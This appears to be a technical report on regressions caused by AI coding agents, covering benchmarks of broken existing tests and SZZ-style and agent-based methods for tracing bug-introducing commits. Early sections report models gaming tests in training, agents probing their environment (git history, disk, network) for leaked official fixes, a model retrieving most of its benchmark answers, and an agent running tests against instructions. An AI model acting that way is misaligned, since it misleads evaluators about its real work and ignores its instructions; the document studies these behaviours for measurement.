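Reducing the reward for detected cheating during training on the arithmetic game lowered the second model's HumanEval rate from 38% to as little as 15%. This is the nearest parallel to adding pass-to-pass tests to a reward, and it suggests that a penalty can change behaviour on tasks where it does not apply. The parallel is loose, though, because copying a known answer is a much simpler behaviour than failing to notice what other code uses a function.

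In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit produced less gaming than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't easily carry a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to another. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B also had a gaming rate of only 17% on HumanEval, less than half the rate of the two older Qwen models.

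None of these experiments measured regressions. The contest problems and the arithmetic game were self-contained tasks with no existing software to break. Gaming a test earns reward directly, whereas a regression such as merging a customer's tags earns nothing and persists only if it accompanies behaviour that is rewarded. One would therefore expect training to have a weaker and less consistent effect on hidden regressions than on gaming.

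### Newer models on the same tasks

For TensorBench, their benchmark of extensions to an array library, Yan and Kjolstad ran several generations of two commercial model families on the same 199 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 72 (36.2%) | 56 (28.1%) |
| Codex 5.4 | 77 (38.7%) | 73 (36.7%) |
| Codex 5.5 | 117 (58.8%) | 47 (23.6%) |
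| Claude 4.6 | 85 (42.7%) | 54 (27.1%) |
| Claude 4.7 | 129 (64.8%) | 32 (16.1%) |

Codex 5.4 passed more tasks than Codex 5.3 but also broke existing tests more often, as one would expect from the argument about rewards. But Codex 5.5 and Claude 4.7 both passed far more tasks than their predecessors and broke fewer tests. So a higher pass rate can come with either more or fewer regressions.

The evidence for a rise from Codex 5.3 to 5.4 is also fairly weak. If the two rates were the same and the patches were independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. Codex 5.4 passed only five more tasks than Codex 5.3. The evidence for a fall from Codex 5.4 to 5.5 is much stronger, because a difference that large would occur only about 0.5% of the time under the same assumptions.

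The table can't show the effect of reinforcement learning, whatever the true rates are. The developers have not said how the rewards changed between generations. The generations also differ in more than the amount of training, because Codex 5.3 ran on a specialised coding model (GPT-5.3-Codex), while the later two ran on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Each task also told the agent not to run the test suite, which is the most obvious way to find a regression. The results may therefore reflect how carefully an agent reasons about code more than how often it would break things in normal use. Claude 4.7 ran tests anyway in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. Yan and Kjolstad found little relation between running tests and success for any given agent, but an agent that sometimes ignores the instruction still has one more way to find regressions than an agent that always follows it.

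Codex 5.5 had 19 failures in which all the tests it had written passed but an older test broke, more than any other agent. A reward based only on tests of the new feature would have accepted these patches, while one that also included the existing test suite would have rejected all 19.

### Is searching for the answer a learned shortcut?

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui examines a different shortcut, in which an agent searches its surroundings for the official fix instead of working one out. Gui argues that models learned this from reinforcement learning on tasks that leaked the answer. If so, training on real repositories produced a bad habit that nobody introduced on purpose.

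Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The agents could read files but not change them. They had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later commits from the repositories, so they could not look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

The other eight models nevertheless made at least one suspicious search on 18 of the 20 tasks. Some looked for later commits on other branches, some searched the internal storage of Git (the system that records a project's history), and some searched the whole disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the stored history. It searched the history, tried the network and then searched the disk before making its own plan.

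In the runs, many models searched for answers even when this couldn't succeed. This is consistent with a habit that used to work, but the experiment can't establish where such a habit came from because Gui tested only finished models, with no versions from before reinforcement learning. The models could have picked up the same commands from public discussions of benchmark leaks, or by imitating records of other agents' work, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. An agent that is stuck might also search widely because searching is often useful. Gui rightly presents the learned shortcut as a position rather than a measured result.

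Some of the searches may also have been legitimate. Gui's most severe category includes listing installed libraries and system header files, which a programmer might do for good reasons. Gui accepts that explanation for one task about a broken build, and the only pattern recorded for Claude Opus 4.8 came from that task.

The same Claude model looks very different when it can find the answer. Cursor, a company with its own coding model, checked Claude Opus 4.8's records on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes rather than working them out. When Cursor sealed the later history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking. Retrieval still added about 14 points, and it would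 have earned extra reward in a training environment with the same leaks.

An agent that copies the maintainers' own fix has gamed the task, but the copied patch is probably less likely to break existing code than one the agent would have written itself. If training on tasks that leak the fix teaches agents to copy it, gaming could rise while measured regressions fall, and the regressions would return once the agents work on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

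## Regressions that build up over many changes

Most benchmarks restore the repository after each task, which removes anything the agent broke. In a real project the broken code stays, and the next change builds on it. A good score on single tasks can therefore hide serious damage, because small risks add up and some damage only matters once later code depends on it. Even in a long project, running only the tests for the latest request would miss much of this damage, so *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) also checks earlier requirements that still apply.

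### From one change to twenty

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a regression, whatever happened before. The chance that $n$ changes cause at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

for $p = 0.02$ and $n = 20$. Over 50 changes it is 64%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because some projects are easier to break than others. If half of all projects had a 4% risk per change and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but only 28% of 20-change sequences would contain a regression. Cuadron and Gupta found that difficulty varied greatly between their 20-request chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the results were independent, we would expect less than one such chain out of 280.

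Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. When an agent had failed one request without being told, it failed the next request's own tests about 18 percentage points more often. This is partly because hard requests tend to come together. But the broken code also contributed, since agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers' code instead.

These figures measure failures on new requests, not breaks in old behaviour. If regressions do make further regressions more likely, the chance of at least one stays the same, because it depends only on what happens up to the first, but the affected projects would have more of them. The formula shows why a 2% rate deserves attention, but evaluators have to run 20 changes to find out how much breaks over that many.

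### How SWE-CI works

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 such long tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and agents have to develop the older version until it passes the newer version's tests. The project's dependencies are the same in both versions. A task runs as follows:

1. The system runs the newer version's tests on the current code and lists the ones that don't pass.
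2. One agent, the "architect", reads the failing tests and the code and writes up to five requirements.
3. A second agent, the "programmer", edits the code to meet them.
4. The system runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

Both agents normally run on the same model. The tests are visible to them, but they are not allowed to run them. SWE-CI therefore measures how often agents break behaviour they could have looked up, and it cannot count hidden regressions. The ban on running tests probably also makes regressions more common than in normal use.

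The main score tracks progress. Let $x$ be the number of tests that the current code passes, $x_{\text{old}}$ the number that the older version passes and $x_{\text{new}}$ the number that the newer version passes. The agents' progress is

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x-x_{\text{old}}}{x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}}} & \text{if } x \ge x_{\text{old}}, \\[2ex] \dfrac{x}{x_{\text{old}}}-1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

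so it is 1 when the agents have closed the whole gap and −1 when they have broken every test that used to pass. EvoScore is a weighted average over the $N$ rounds. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the progress values after each round and $\gamma$ is a number no smaller than 1, then

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ all rounds count equally, and a larger $\gamma$ gives later rounds more weight. If one agent scores 0.8 and then 0.4, and another scores 0.4 and then 0.8, both get 0.6 with $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 2$, the first gets 0.53 and the second gets 0.67.

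EvoScore is a poor measure of regressions because $x$ is a net count. Suppose the older version passes 100 tests and the newer one 150. An agent that gains 40 tests and breaks 10 makes the same progress (0.6) as one that gains 30 and breaks none.

Chen and colleagues therefore also report the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any round. They tested 20 models from eight providers. Most had a rate below 0.25, so they broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, exceeded 0.5. *SWE-CI Benchmark*, a page on the website stateofai.pages.dev, gives a rate of 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6.

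The differences between models may reflect carefulness less than they seem to, because stronger models finished early while weaker ones tended to use up all their rounds. Finishing in fewer rounds is a real advantage, but it is different from making safer edits. For example, a strong model might need 5 rounds and have a zero-regression rate of 0.76, while a weak one needs 20 and has a rate of 0.25. If the risk in each round is independent, the strong model causes a regression in 5.3% of its rounds and the weak one in 6.7%.

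Newer models still regularly break working code. Claude Opus 5.5 caused at least one regression in 22.9% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, GPT-6 Astra in 35.1% and Kimi K3 in 42.8%. Comparing these results with SWE-CI's wouldn't measure improvement, because the tasks differ and these agents could run tests.

### Agents working on agents' code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 larger tasks from seven projects, both in isolation and continuously. Scores were above 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when agents kept building on their own code. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate while unrepaired regressions accumulated. A drop like this could mean that agents write code that is hard to extend, or only that the code they were building on was already broken.

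Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tried to isolate the first explanation with a method called CodeThread. They take an ordinary benchmark task, delete the bodies of selected functions and have an agent rewrite them. They keep the result only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails the fail-to-pass tests. The agent then attempts the original issue twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the human code.

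Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted tasks from four benchmarks. Scores were lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, higher in 3 and the same in 1. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The smallest benchmark had only 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared, so differences of 6 or 12 points there amount to one or two tasks.

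Pooling all 406 shared tasks gives a steadier estimate. The models solved 51.2% of them on human code and 45.8% on agent code. GPT-5 solved 187 tasks on each, while GLM 4.7 solved 212 on human code and 173 on agent code. Each model ran only once per task, so some of the variation is chance.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did not filter out broken code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes from the developers' earlier patches and, separately, from its own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 such pairs. The table shows the effect of starting from the agent's own code, in percentage points:

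| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

Both runs start from identical code on the first change, and the difference there was +1.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the later drops. The results in the last column partly follow from how it is defined, because code that starts with a failing test counts as a failure unless the agent repairs it. The column for the new task is a fairer measure of whether the work became harder.

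### Broken behaviour or untidy code?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the 5.6-point gap comes mainly from inherited test failures rather than from code that is harder to maintain. Their data support this conclusion, since cases where an earlier test was already failing account for about 92% of the gap when the two groups are weighted by size.

One of their examples shows how a mistake spreads. An agent working on a library for reading patches had to add a function that accepts text. Its version dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

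But an inherited failure may not be a regression. The agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so much of what they inherited was probably work they had never finished. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. SWE-Maintain shows that building on broken code is harmful, but not how much of the harm comes from breaking behaviour that once worked.

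The evidence that untidy code does no harm is weaker. The cases where all earlier tests passed were easier: agents starting from the developers' code succeeded in 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the others. Agents may write untidy code mainly on hard tasks. The confidence interval for the difference in solving the new task is −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a modest drop in success is also possible.

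Cuadron and Gupta's experiment helps with the first problem because they let each agent retry until its earlier work passed every hidden test. Agents then did about 1 point worse when building on their own code than on the developers' code. Across eleven models, the difference ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and three models did clearly worse, by 3 to 4 points. Working code written by an agent therefore seems to be nearly as good a base as working code written by developers.

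CodeThread is probably not a counterexample, although its agent code had passed the tests and the gap was still 5.5 points. Patel and colleagues found that differences in how the rewritten code checked its input or handled errors helped predict where agents would fail, while its length and complexity did not. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the human code raised an error. Among tasks where the two versions gave different results, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when there was such a change (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

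If other code relied on that error, the rewritten function contains a hidden regression, because it lost behaviour that the tests did not check. Broken behaviour may therefore explain some of CodeThread's gap too, but it can't explain all of it. A language model traced only 20.6% of the failures it examined to these differences, and most of the rest have no known cause.

Code that works can also be a poor base for later changes. In another SWE-Maintain example, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined a replacement for a missing Python 2 function once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the current task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later commits added code that relied on the developers' definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. A developer adding that code to the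 agent's version would probably have noticed the missing definition immediately, so replaying old commits may exaggerate this kind of problem.

Broken behaviour is the better-supported explanation for most of the gap, especially on small tasks. SWE-Maintain's typical reference patch changes 17 lines, while CodeThread's largest drop was on a benchmark with long edits across several files, where structure may matter more. None of these experiments had people do the follow-up work, so they don't measure how hard agents' code is for a human to maintain.

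### Temporary and lasting regressions

Some regressions disappear when a later change repairs them. A regression is temporary if the test that caught it passes again after a later change, and lasting if the test still fails at the end. In the invented shop, three changes might go like this:

| Behaviour tested | Before | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices with spaces | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Temporary regression |
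| Tags | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Lasting regression |
| Discounts, added by change 1 | None | Pass | Fail | Fail | Lasting regression |
| Prices with commas | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Never fixed, so not a regression |

Running the tests only at the end finds three failures, one of which is not a regression, and misses the regression that the agent introduced and later fixed. SWE-CI's zero-regression rate counts this sequence as a failure, but it would also do so if the agent had repaired everything it broke, so it doesn't distinguish temporary regressions from lasting ones.

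*LoopsBench* (2026) counts each time a previously passing test fails at a later checkpoint, and divides the total by the number of times this could have happened. The count includes both kinds of regression, except for any that the agent repairs between checkpoints. A low rate means little if the agent solved few tasks, since it had little of its own work to break. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of repeated repairs to infrastructure code, adds a self-correction rate, the share of broken checks that pass again later. In the table above, this rate is one in three.

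Agents that get no feedback repair few of their mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, between 14% and 33% of failing tests later passed, depending on the model, although the failing tests include those for requests that the agent never completed. Claude Opus 5.5 ended 66.7% of its chains with every test passing. It made no mistakes in 55.8% of its chains and had repaired its mistakes by the end in another 11%.

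Telling agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised the share of newly failing tests they repaired from 8–30% to 28–60%. But it also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. Each repair is another change that can break something, so feedback can improve the final code while causing more regressions along the way.

Regressions near the end of a sequence have less time to be repaired, so they look more permanent than early ones. A fairer comparison would measure the share of regressions repaired within, say, five changes, and leave out those with fewer than five changes after them.

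Whether temporary regressions matter depends on when the code reaches users. If the changes are drafts of one pull request, only regressions that remain at the end do harm. If the project releases every change, a temporary regression affects users until someone fixes it, and the evaluator should also report how long that took.

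## Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

If no test catches a regression, developers may not notice it until months later, after many other changes. They then have a bug report and eventually a fix, but they may not know which commit introduced the bug. Finding that commit makes it possible to study hidden regressions in ordinary projects, where nobody set tests aside in advance.

There are two main ways to find the commit that introduced a bug. Tracing starts from the fix and works backwards through the version history, usually without running the program. Bisection runs a test on older versions to find the earliest one that fails.

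### The basic SZZ method

SZZ, the best-known tracing method, comes from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* It has four steps:

1. Find a bug-fixing commit. The method looks for a bug number or a word such as "fixed" in the commit message and checks the number against the project's bug database.
2. Compare the fix with the version just before it, and list the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
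3. Look up which commit last changed each of those lines before the fix. In Git, the command for this is `git blame`.
4. Discard any commit made after someone reported the bug, since it cannot have caused the reported failure.

The remaining commits are suspected of introducing the bug. In the original paper's example, a user reports a bug on 3 April 2003, and the fix changes three lines. Programmers had last changed those lines on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June, so only the February commit can be responsible. SZZ still keeps a commit made after the report if it was itself a fix, because it may have been a failed first attempt, or if it is a plausible cause of some other bug.

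SZZ assumes that the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the bug. Śliwerski and colleagues used it to look for patterns in when programmers make mistakes, but they did not measure how often it finds the right commit.

### A reformatted line

Suppose the invented shop takes 10% off orders of 100 euros or more. A single line sets the discount, and four commits touch it:

| Commit | Date | Author | The line afterwards |
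|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | Person | `rate=10 if total>=100 else 0` |
| 2 | 3 March | Agent | `rate=10 if total>100 else 0` |
| 3 | 8 April | Person | `rate = 10 if total > 100 else 0` |
| 4 (the fix) | 22 May | Person | `rate = 10 if total >= 100 else 0` |

The agent's commit causes a regression, because a customer who spends exactly 100 euros no longer gets the discount. Commit 3 only adds spaces. A customer complains on 20 May, and commit 4 repairs the rule.

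A diff shows a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so SZZ starts from the deleted line, `rate = 10 if total > 100 else 0`. The last commit to change that line was commit 3, which passes the date check because it is older than the complaint. SZZ therefore returns commit 3 and attributes the agent's mistake to the person who added the spaces.

If the customer had complained earlier, on 1 April, basic SZZ would have returned nothing. The date rule would have removed commit 3, and basic SZZ goes only one commit back for each line.

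Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, describe almost the same problem, in which someone moves a bracket on a line that already contains a bug. Their variant, AG-SZZ, ignores changes to formatting, comments and blank lines, and follows each line through successive versions. In the shop example, it skips commit 3 and returns commit 2, which the agent made.

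### A fix that only adds code

Now suppose the agent made a different mistake. The shop subtracts a voucher from the price, and a check used to stop the result from going below zero. The agent removed the check while simplifying the function, and the later fix puts it back:

```diff
 def amount_due(total, voucher):
     due = total - voucher
+    if due < 0:
+        due = 0
     return due
```

This fix deletes no lines, so the list in step 2 is empty and step 3 has nothing to look up. SZZ therefore returns no commit, whether or not it ignores formatting.

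The agent's deletion left no line for `git blame` to trace. Tools can look up the neighbouring lines instead, as a variant called A-SZZ does. Here that would give the commit that last changed `due = total - voucher`, probably when someone first wrote the function, rather than the agent's commit.

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, found that 17.47% of 76,046 bug fixes in the Linux kernel delete no lines, while only 0.7% of the bug-introducing commits add no lines. The 0.7% figure probably understates how often deleting code causes regressions, because an agent can delete a check in one place and add code elsewhere in the same commit.

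*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness on 279 small artificial histories with known correct answers, using four SZZ tools in nine configurations. In the 14 histories where a bug came from missing code and the fix only added code, no configuration returned a commit.

### What the variants correct

Most later versions of SZZ try to correct its errors by changing which commits it skips or which of several candidates it keeps, but each correction can introduce a new error.

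| Variant | What it changes | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SZZ | Skips changes to comments, blank lines and formatting | In Python, a change of indentation can alter what the code does |
| MA-SZZ | Also skips commits that change no code themselves, such as merges or new file permissions | A merge can bring together two changes that only fail in combination |
| RA-SZZ | Also skips refactoring, meaning changes to the structure of code that should not alter its behaviour | A refactoring may break something by accident |
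| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent candidate | The fix may also touch a line that someone harmlessly edited later |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the candidate that changed the most lines | A one-line mistake loses to a large, harmless commit |
| V-SZZ | Follows each line back to the earliest commit that changed it | The earliest version of the line may have been correct |

V-SZZ is meant for security flaws, which often date from the first version of the code. It works poorly for regressions, because the oldest version of the line is often correct. In the discount example, V-SZZ returns commit 1, which had the right rule.

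RA-SZZ depends on tools that recognise refactoring in Java, so it offers no extra help in a Python or C project. Its weak point also matters for agents, since careless refactoring is one way an agent can cause a regression.

Kim and colleagues tested their corrections, which include a manual check of the fixes, on two Java projects and report removing 38% to 51% of the false positives and 14% to 15% of the false negatives. But they counted an answer as false if it differed from the answer their improved method gave, so the figures measure how much the corrections change the output and are weaker evidence that the new output is right.

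Higo and colleagues tried a different remedy for formatting changes. They rewrote each history so that every symbol had its own line, which removes changes in spacing. This solved 31 histories that basic SZZ had failed on but failed on 23 that basic SZZ had solved, so it mostly exchanged one type of error for another. One of the new failures involved a fix that changed `return locked` to `return !locked`. With one symbol per line, the fix only inserts `!`, so there is again no deleted line to trace.

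Looking further back can also return commits that didn't introduce the bug. SZZ Unleashed normally follows each line through three commits. In the discount example, it would return the reformatting commit, the agent's commit and the commit that added the original rule. Across the artificial histories, this deeper search found more of the true commits but returned so many others that it was exactly right in only 28 of the 279 cases, compared with 156 when the tool looked one commit back.

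### Bugs whose origin the developers recorded

To measure how accurately a method traces bugs, researchers need bugs whose origin they already know. In early evaluations, researchers judged the origin themselves, often for software they had never worked on. For *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) instead searched for fixes whose developers had named the commit that introduced the bug, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". They started with 19.6 million commits on GitHub and, after reading the promising commit messages, kept 1,930 fixes from 1,625 projects.

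Since October 2013, Linux developers have routinely added a line to each fix that begins with "Fixes:" and gives the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug. Reviewers see this line along with the patch. All 76,046 fixes that Lyu and colleagues collected include one.

The labels are mostly accurate. Lyu and colleagues examined a random sample of 383 and judged that 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. They saw no connection in 2% and did not know the kernel well enough to judge another 7%. Most of the rest were partly right, for example because the named commit had introduced the function but not the flaw in it.

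Both collections leave out bugs whose origin the developers never found. Those bugs are probably harder to trace, so the scores below may be better than scores on typical bugs.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that $B$ is the set of commits that really introduced a bug and $\hat{B}$ is the set that a method returns. Precision is the share of returned commits that are right, and recall is the share of the right commits that the method returned:

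$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|\hat{B}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|B|}.$$

F1 combines them in a single number that is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If one commit introduced the bug and a method returns that commit and three others, the method's recall is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4.

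Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, compared ten methods on 200 fixes from the Linux collection. They averaged precision and recall over the fixes and then calculated F1:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MA-SZZ and RA-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| V-SZZ | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
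| R-SZZ | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| L-SZZ | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Every rule-based variant scored below basic SZZ, the 2005 method. Some of the differences are too small to mean much with 200 fixes, and the order changes with the data. On C and C++ projects from GitHub, for example, R-SZZ beat basic SZZ by 0.59 to 0.53. A newer variant is not necessarily more accurate on a given project.

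The larger gains come from methods that use a language model. LLM4SZZ, from 2025, has a model pick out the statements in the fix that seem most relevant to the bug, or judge each candidate commit after giving it more of the surrounding code. It still depends on `git blame` to find the candidate commits.

### How the agents search

SZZ-Agent has an agent read the bug fix and each commit that basic SZZ returned. The agent then chooses the commit that introduced the bug or answers that none of them did.

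If the agent chooses none of SZZ's candidates, or if SZZ found none, it considers every earlier commit that changed any file in the fix. It opens the version in the middle of that history, compares the code with the versions just before and after the fix, and decides whether the bug was already there. If it was, the commit that introduced it is in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half. The agent repeats this until about 30 commits remain and then picks one of them, without running the program at any point.

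Risse and Böhme then found that most of this procedure was unnecessary. Simple-SZZ-Agent receives all the candidate commits at once, sometimes more than a thousand, and searches them for short pieces of text. Nearly half of its search terms came from lines the fix removed, and most of the others from the fix's commit message. In one case the fix only added a missing check to the function `smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync`, so basic SZZ had no removed lines to trace. The agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had introduced it.

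The agents might have done well because the training data for their underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, included these fixes. Risse and Böhme therefore tested them on 100 Linux fixes published after the model's training cutoff. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 and the simpler agent 0.82, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. Giving LLM4SZZ the same model raised its score on the original Linux sample only from 0.64 to 0.65, which suggests that the agents' freedom to search matters more than the choice of model.

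A good commit message helps SZZ-Agent find the commit that introduced a bug. Linux developers explain their fixes at length, and when Risse and Böhme withheld the message, the agent's F1 on the recent fixes fell from 0.81 to 0.73. For projects whose messages contain little more than "fix bug", 0.73 is probably the better estimate.

Tracing also works better when the fix changes the same function as the bug-introducing commit. On the 200 Linux fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.89 when both changed the same function and 0.75 when they did not. On Java projects from GitHub, it scored 0.86 and 0.52. Regressions often fall in the harder group, because an agent can break a function by changing another one it relies on, and the person who repairs the damage may change only the broken function.

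The commit that introduced a bug and the commit that fixed it sometimes change different files. Lyu and colleagues give an example from Linux in which a commit changed a constant that several files used. Each file then needed a unit conversion, but the commit missed one. The later fix changed only the missed file, whose history contains no sign of the mistake. Their figures imply that about 7% of the Linux fixes are for bugs introduced by a commit to other files. Simple-SZZ-Agent cannot find these commits because it only searches commits that changed the same files as the fix.

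In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can look outside those files. AgentSZZ has five tools based on Git commands. It can show a commit, run `git blame`, find the commits that added or removed specific text, follow the history of one function, or search the whole project as it stood at some point. The researchers advise it to start with `git blame` and widen the search if that fails.

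In one Linux case, the fix was in a storage driver. `git blame` led AgentSZZ to a refactoring, which it rejected as a mechanical change. It then searched the project for the function that the driver called and followed it into a shared library. There it found the commit that the developers had named as the source of the bug, a rewrite of the library's event handling from four years earlier.

AgentSZZ reached an F1 of 0.748 on 1,500 Linux fixes using GPT-5-mini, a small model. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.77 and 0.81 above, because the studies calculate F1 differently. Risse and Böhme give each fix equal weight, while the AgentSZZ study pools all returned commits before dividing. If a method returns ten wrong commits for one difficult fix, its score drops much more under pooling. On the Java fixes from GitHub, basic SZZ has a recall of 0.68 in both studies, but its F1 is 0.57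 in one and 0.40 in the other.

### Claude Code and the faulty labels

Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave even less guidance. They took 79 Java fixes from the collection of Rosa and colleagues and asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, to find the commits that introduced the bugs. The agent had a command line and the commit history up to the fix, but no internet access, list of candidate commits or instructions on how to search. They ran each case three times.

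Kondo and colleagues also took more care to hide the answers. All 79 messages contained the identifier of the responsible commit, which was a requirement for inclusion in the collection, and 32 also gave other clues, such as a description of the change that caused the bug or the name of the person who made it. The researchers removed both the identifiers and these clues.

Claude Code achieved an F1 of 0.771 with pooled scoring, compared with 0.696 for Simple-SZZ-Agent, the next best method, and 0.392 for basic SZZ. In about 80% of runs, Claude Code first looked through the commit history and then opened the commits that seemed relevant. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`. When the researchers erased every commit message, Claude Code made a third more command-line calls, but its F1 fell only to 0.751, a difference that could easily be chance.

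In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code disagreed with the label in at least one run. Two of the researchers studied these cases and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in 6, the label was wrong in 7, and the other 9 had no single clear answer.

One of the wrong labels belonged to a fix for an Android bug. It named a commit that had changed only the iOS code, and the real culprit was the commit just before it. The nine unclear cases had several causes:

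- In four, an early commit contained a dormant flaw and a later commit triggered it.
- In two, it was debatable whether there was a bug at all. One concerned a warning from a code checker and the other a loss of speed.
- In two, the same change existed on two branches under different identifiers.
- In one, the fix repaired two bugs and the label covered only one of them.

Kondo and colleagues corrected four of the seven wrong labels. They dropped the other three, where they could not establish a single culprit, along with the nine unclear cases. This left 67 cases, on which they scored the saved answers again. All the methods in this table used the same model:

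| Method | F1 on 79 cases, original labels | F1 on 67 cases, revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ | 0.606 | 0.728 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.635 | 0.758 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.685 | 0.806 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.826 |
| Claude Code | 0.771 | 0.938 |

Every method's score rose by at least 0.12, so the old labels had made all of them look worse than they were. The ranking stayed the same, but Claude Code's lead over Simple-SZZ-Agent grew from 0.075 to 0.112.

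The lead is larger partly because the researchers searched for a better answer only where Claude Code had disagreed with the label. If Claude Code agreed with a faulty label and another method had found the true commit, the label stayed and the other method was still marked wrong. Claude Code had also failed each of the 12 dropped cases at least once. By my calculation from the published counts, those cases had supplied at most 2 of its 61 correct answers, so removing them was bound to raise its score.

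 The 0.938 therefore describes bugs with a clear origin, and 0.771 against 0.696 is the fairer comparison between the two leading methods.

The four cases with a dormant flaw matter most for measuring regressions. In each case, Kondo and colleagues found that the test passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. The later commit therefore caused a regression, even though the faulty line was older. AgentSZZ is instructed to ignore commits that only trigger an existing flaw, so it looks for a different commit in such cases. Anyone who uses a tracing method to count regressions has to decide whether to count the commit that introduced the flaw or the one that triggered it, and instruct the agent accordingly.

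### Bisection

Bisection finds the commit at which a test starts to fail. Git has a built-in command for it, `git bisect`, which uses binary search and so halves the number of suspects with each test:

1. Choose a test that shows the bug.
2. Name one "bad" commit where the test fails and one earlier "good" commit where it passes.
3. Git restores a version about halfway between them.
4. Build that version and run the test. If it fails, this version becomes the new bad commit, and if it passes, the new good one.
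5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the good and bad commits are neighbours. The bad one introduced the failure.

In the discount example, the test checks that an order of exactly 100 euros gets 10% off. It passes at commit 1 and fails at commit 3. Git then restores commit 2, the agent's commit, and the test fails there too, so the search identifies commit 2 as the source of the bug. The added spaces don't affect the result. Bisection also works for the missing voucher check, because it doesn't depend on which lines the fix changed.

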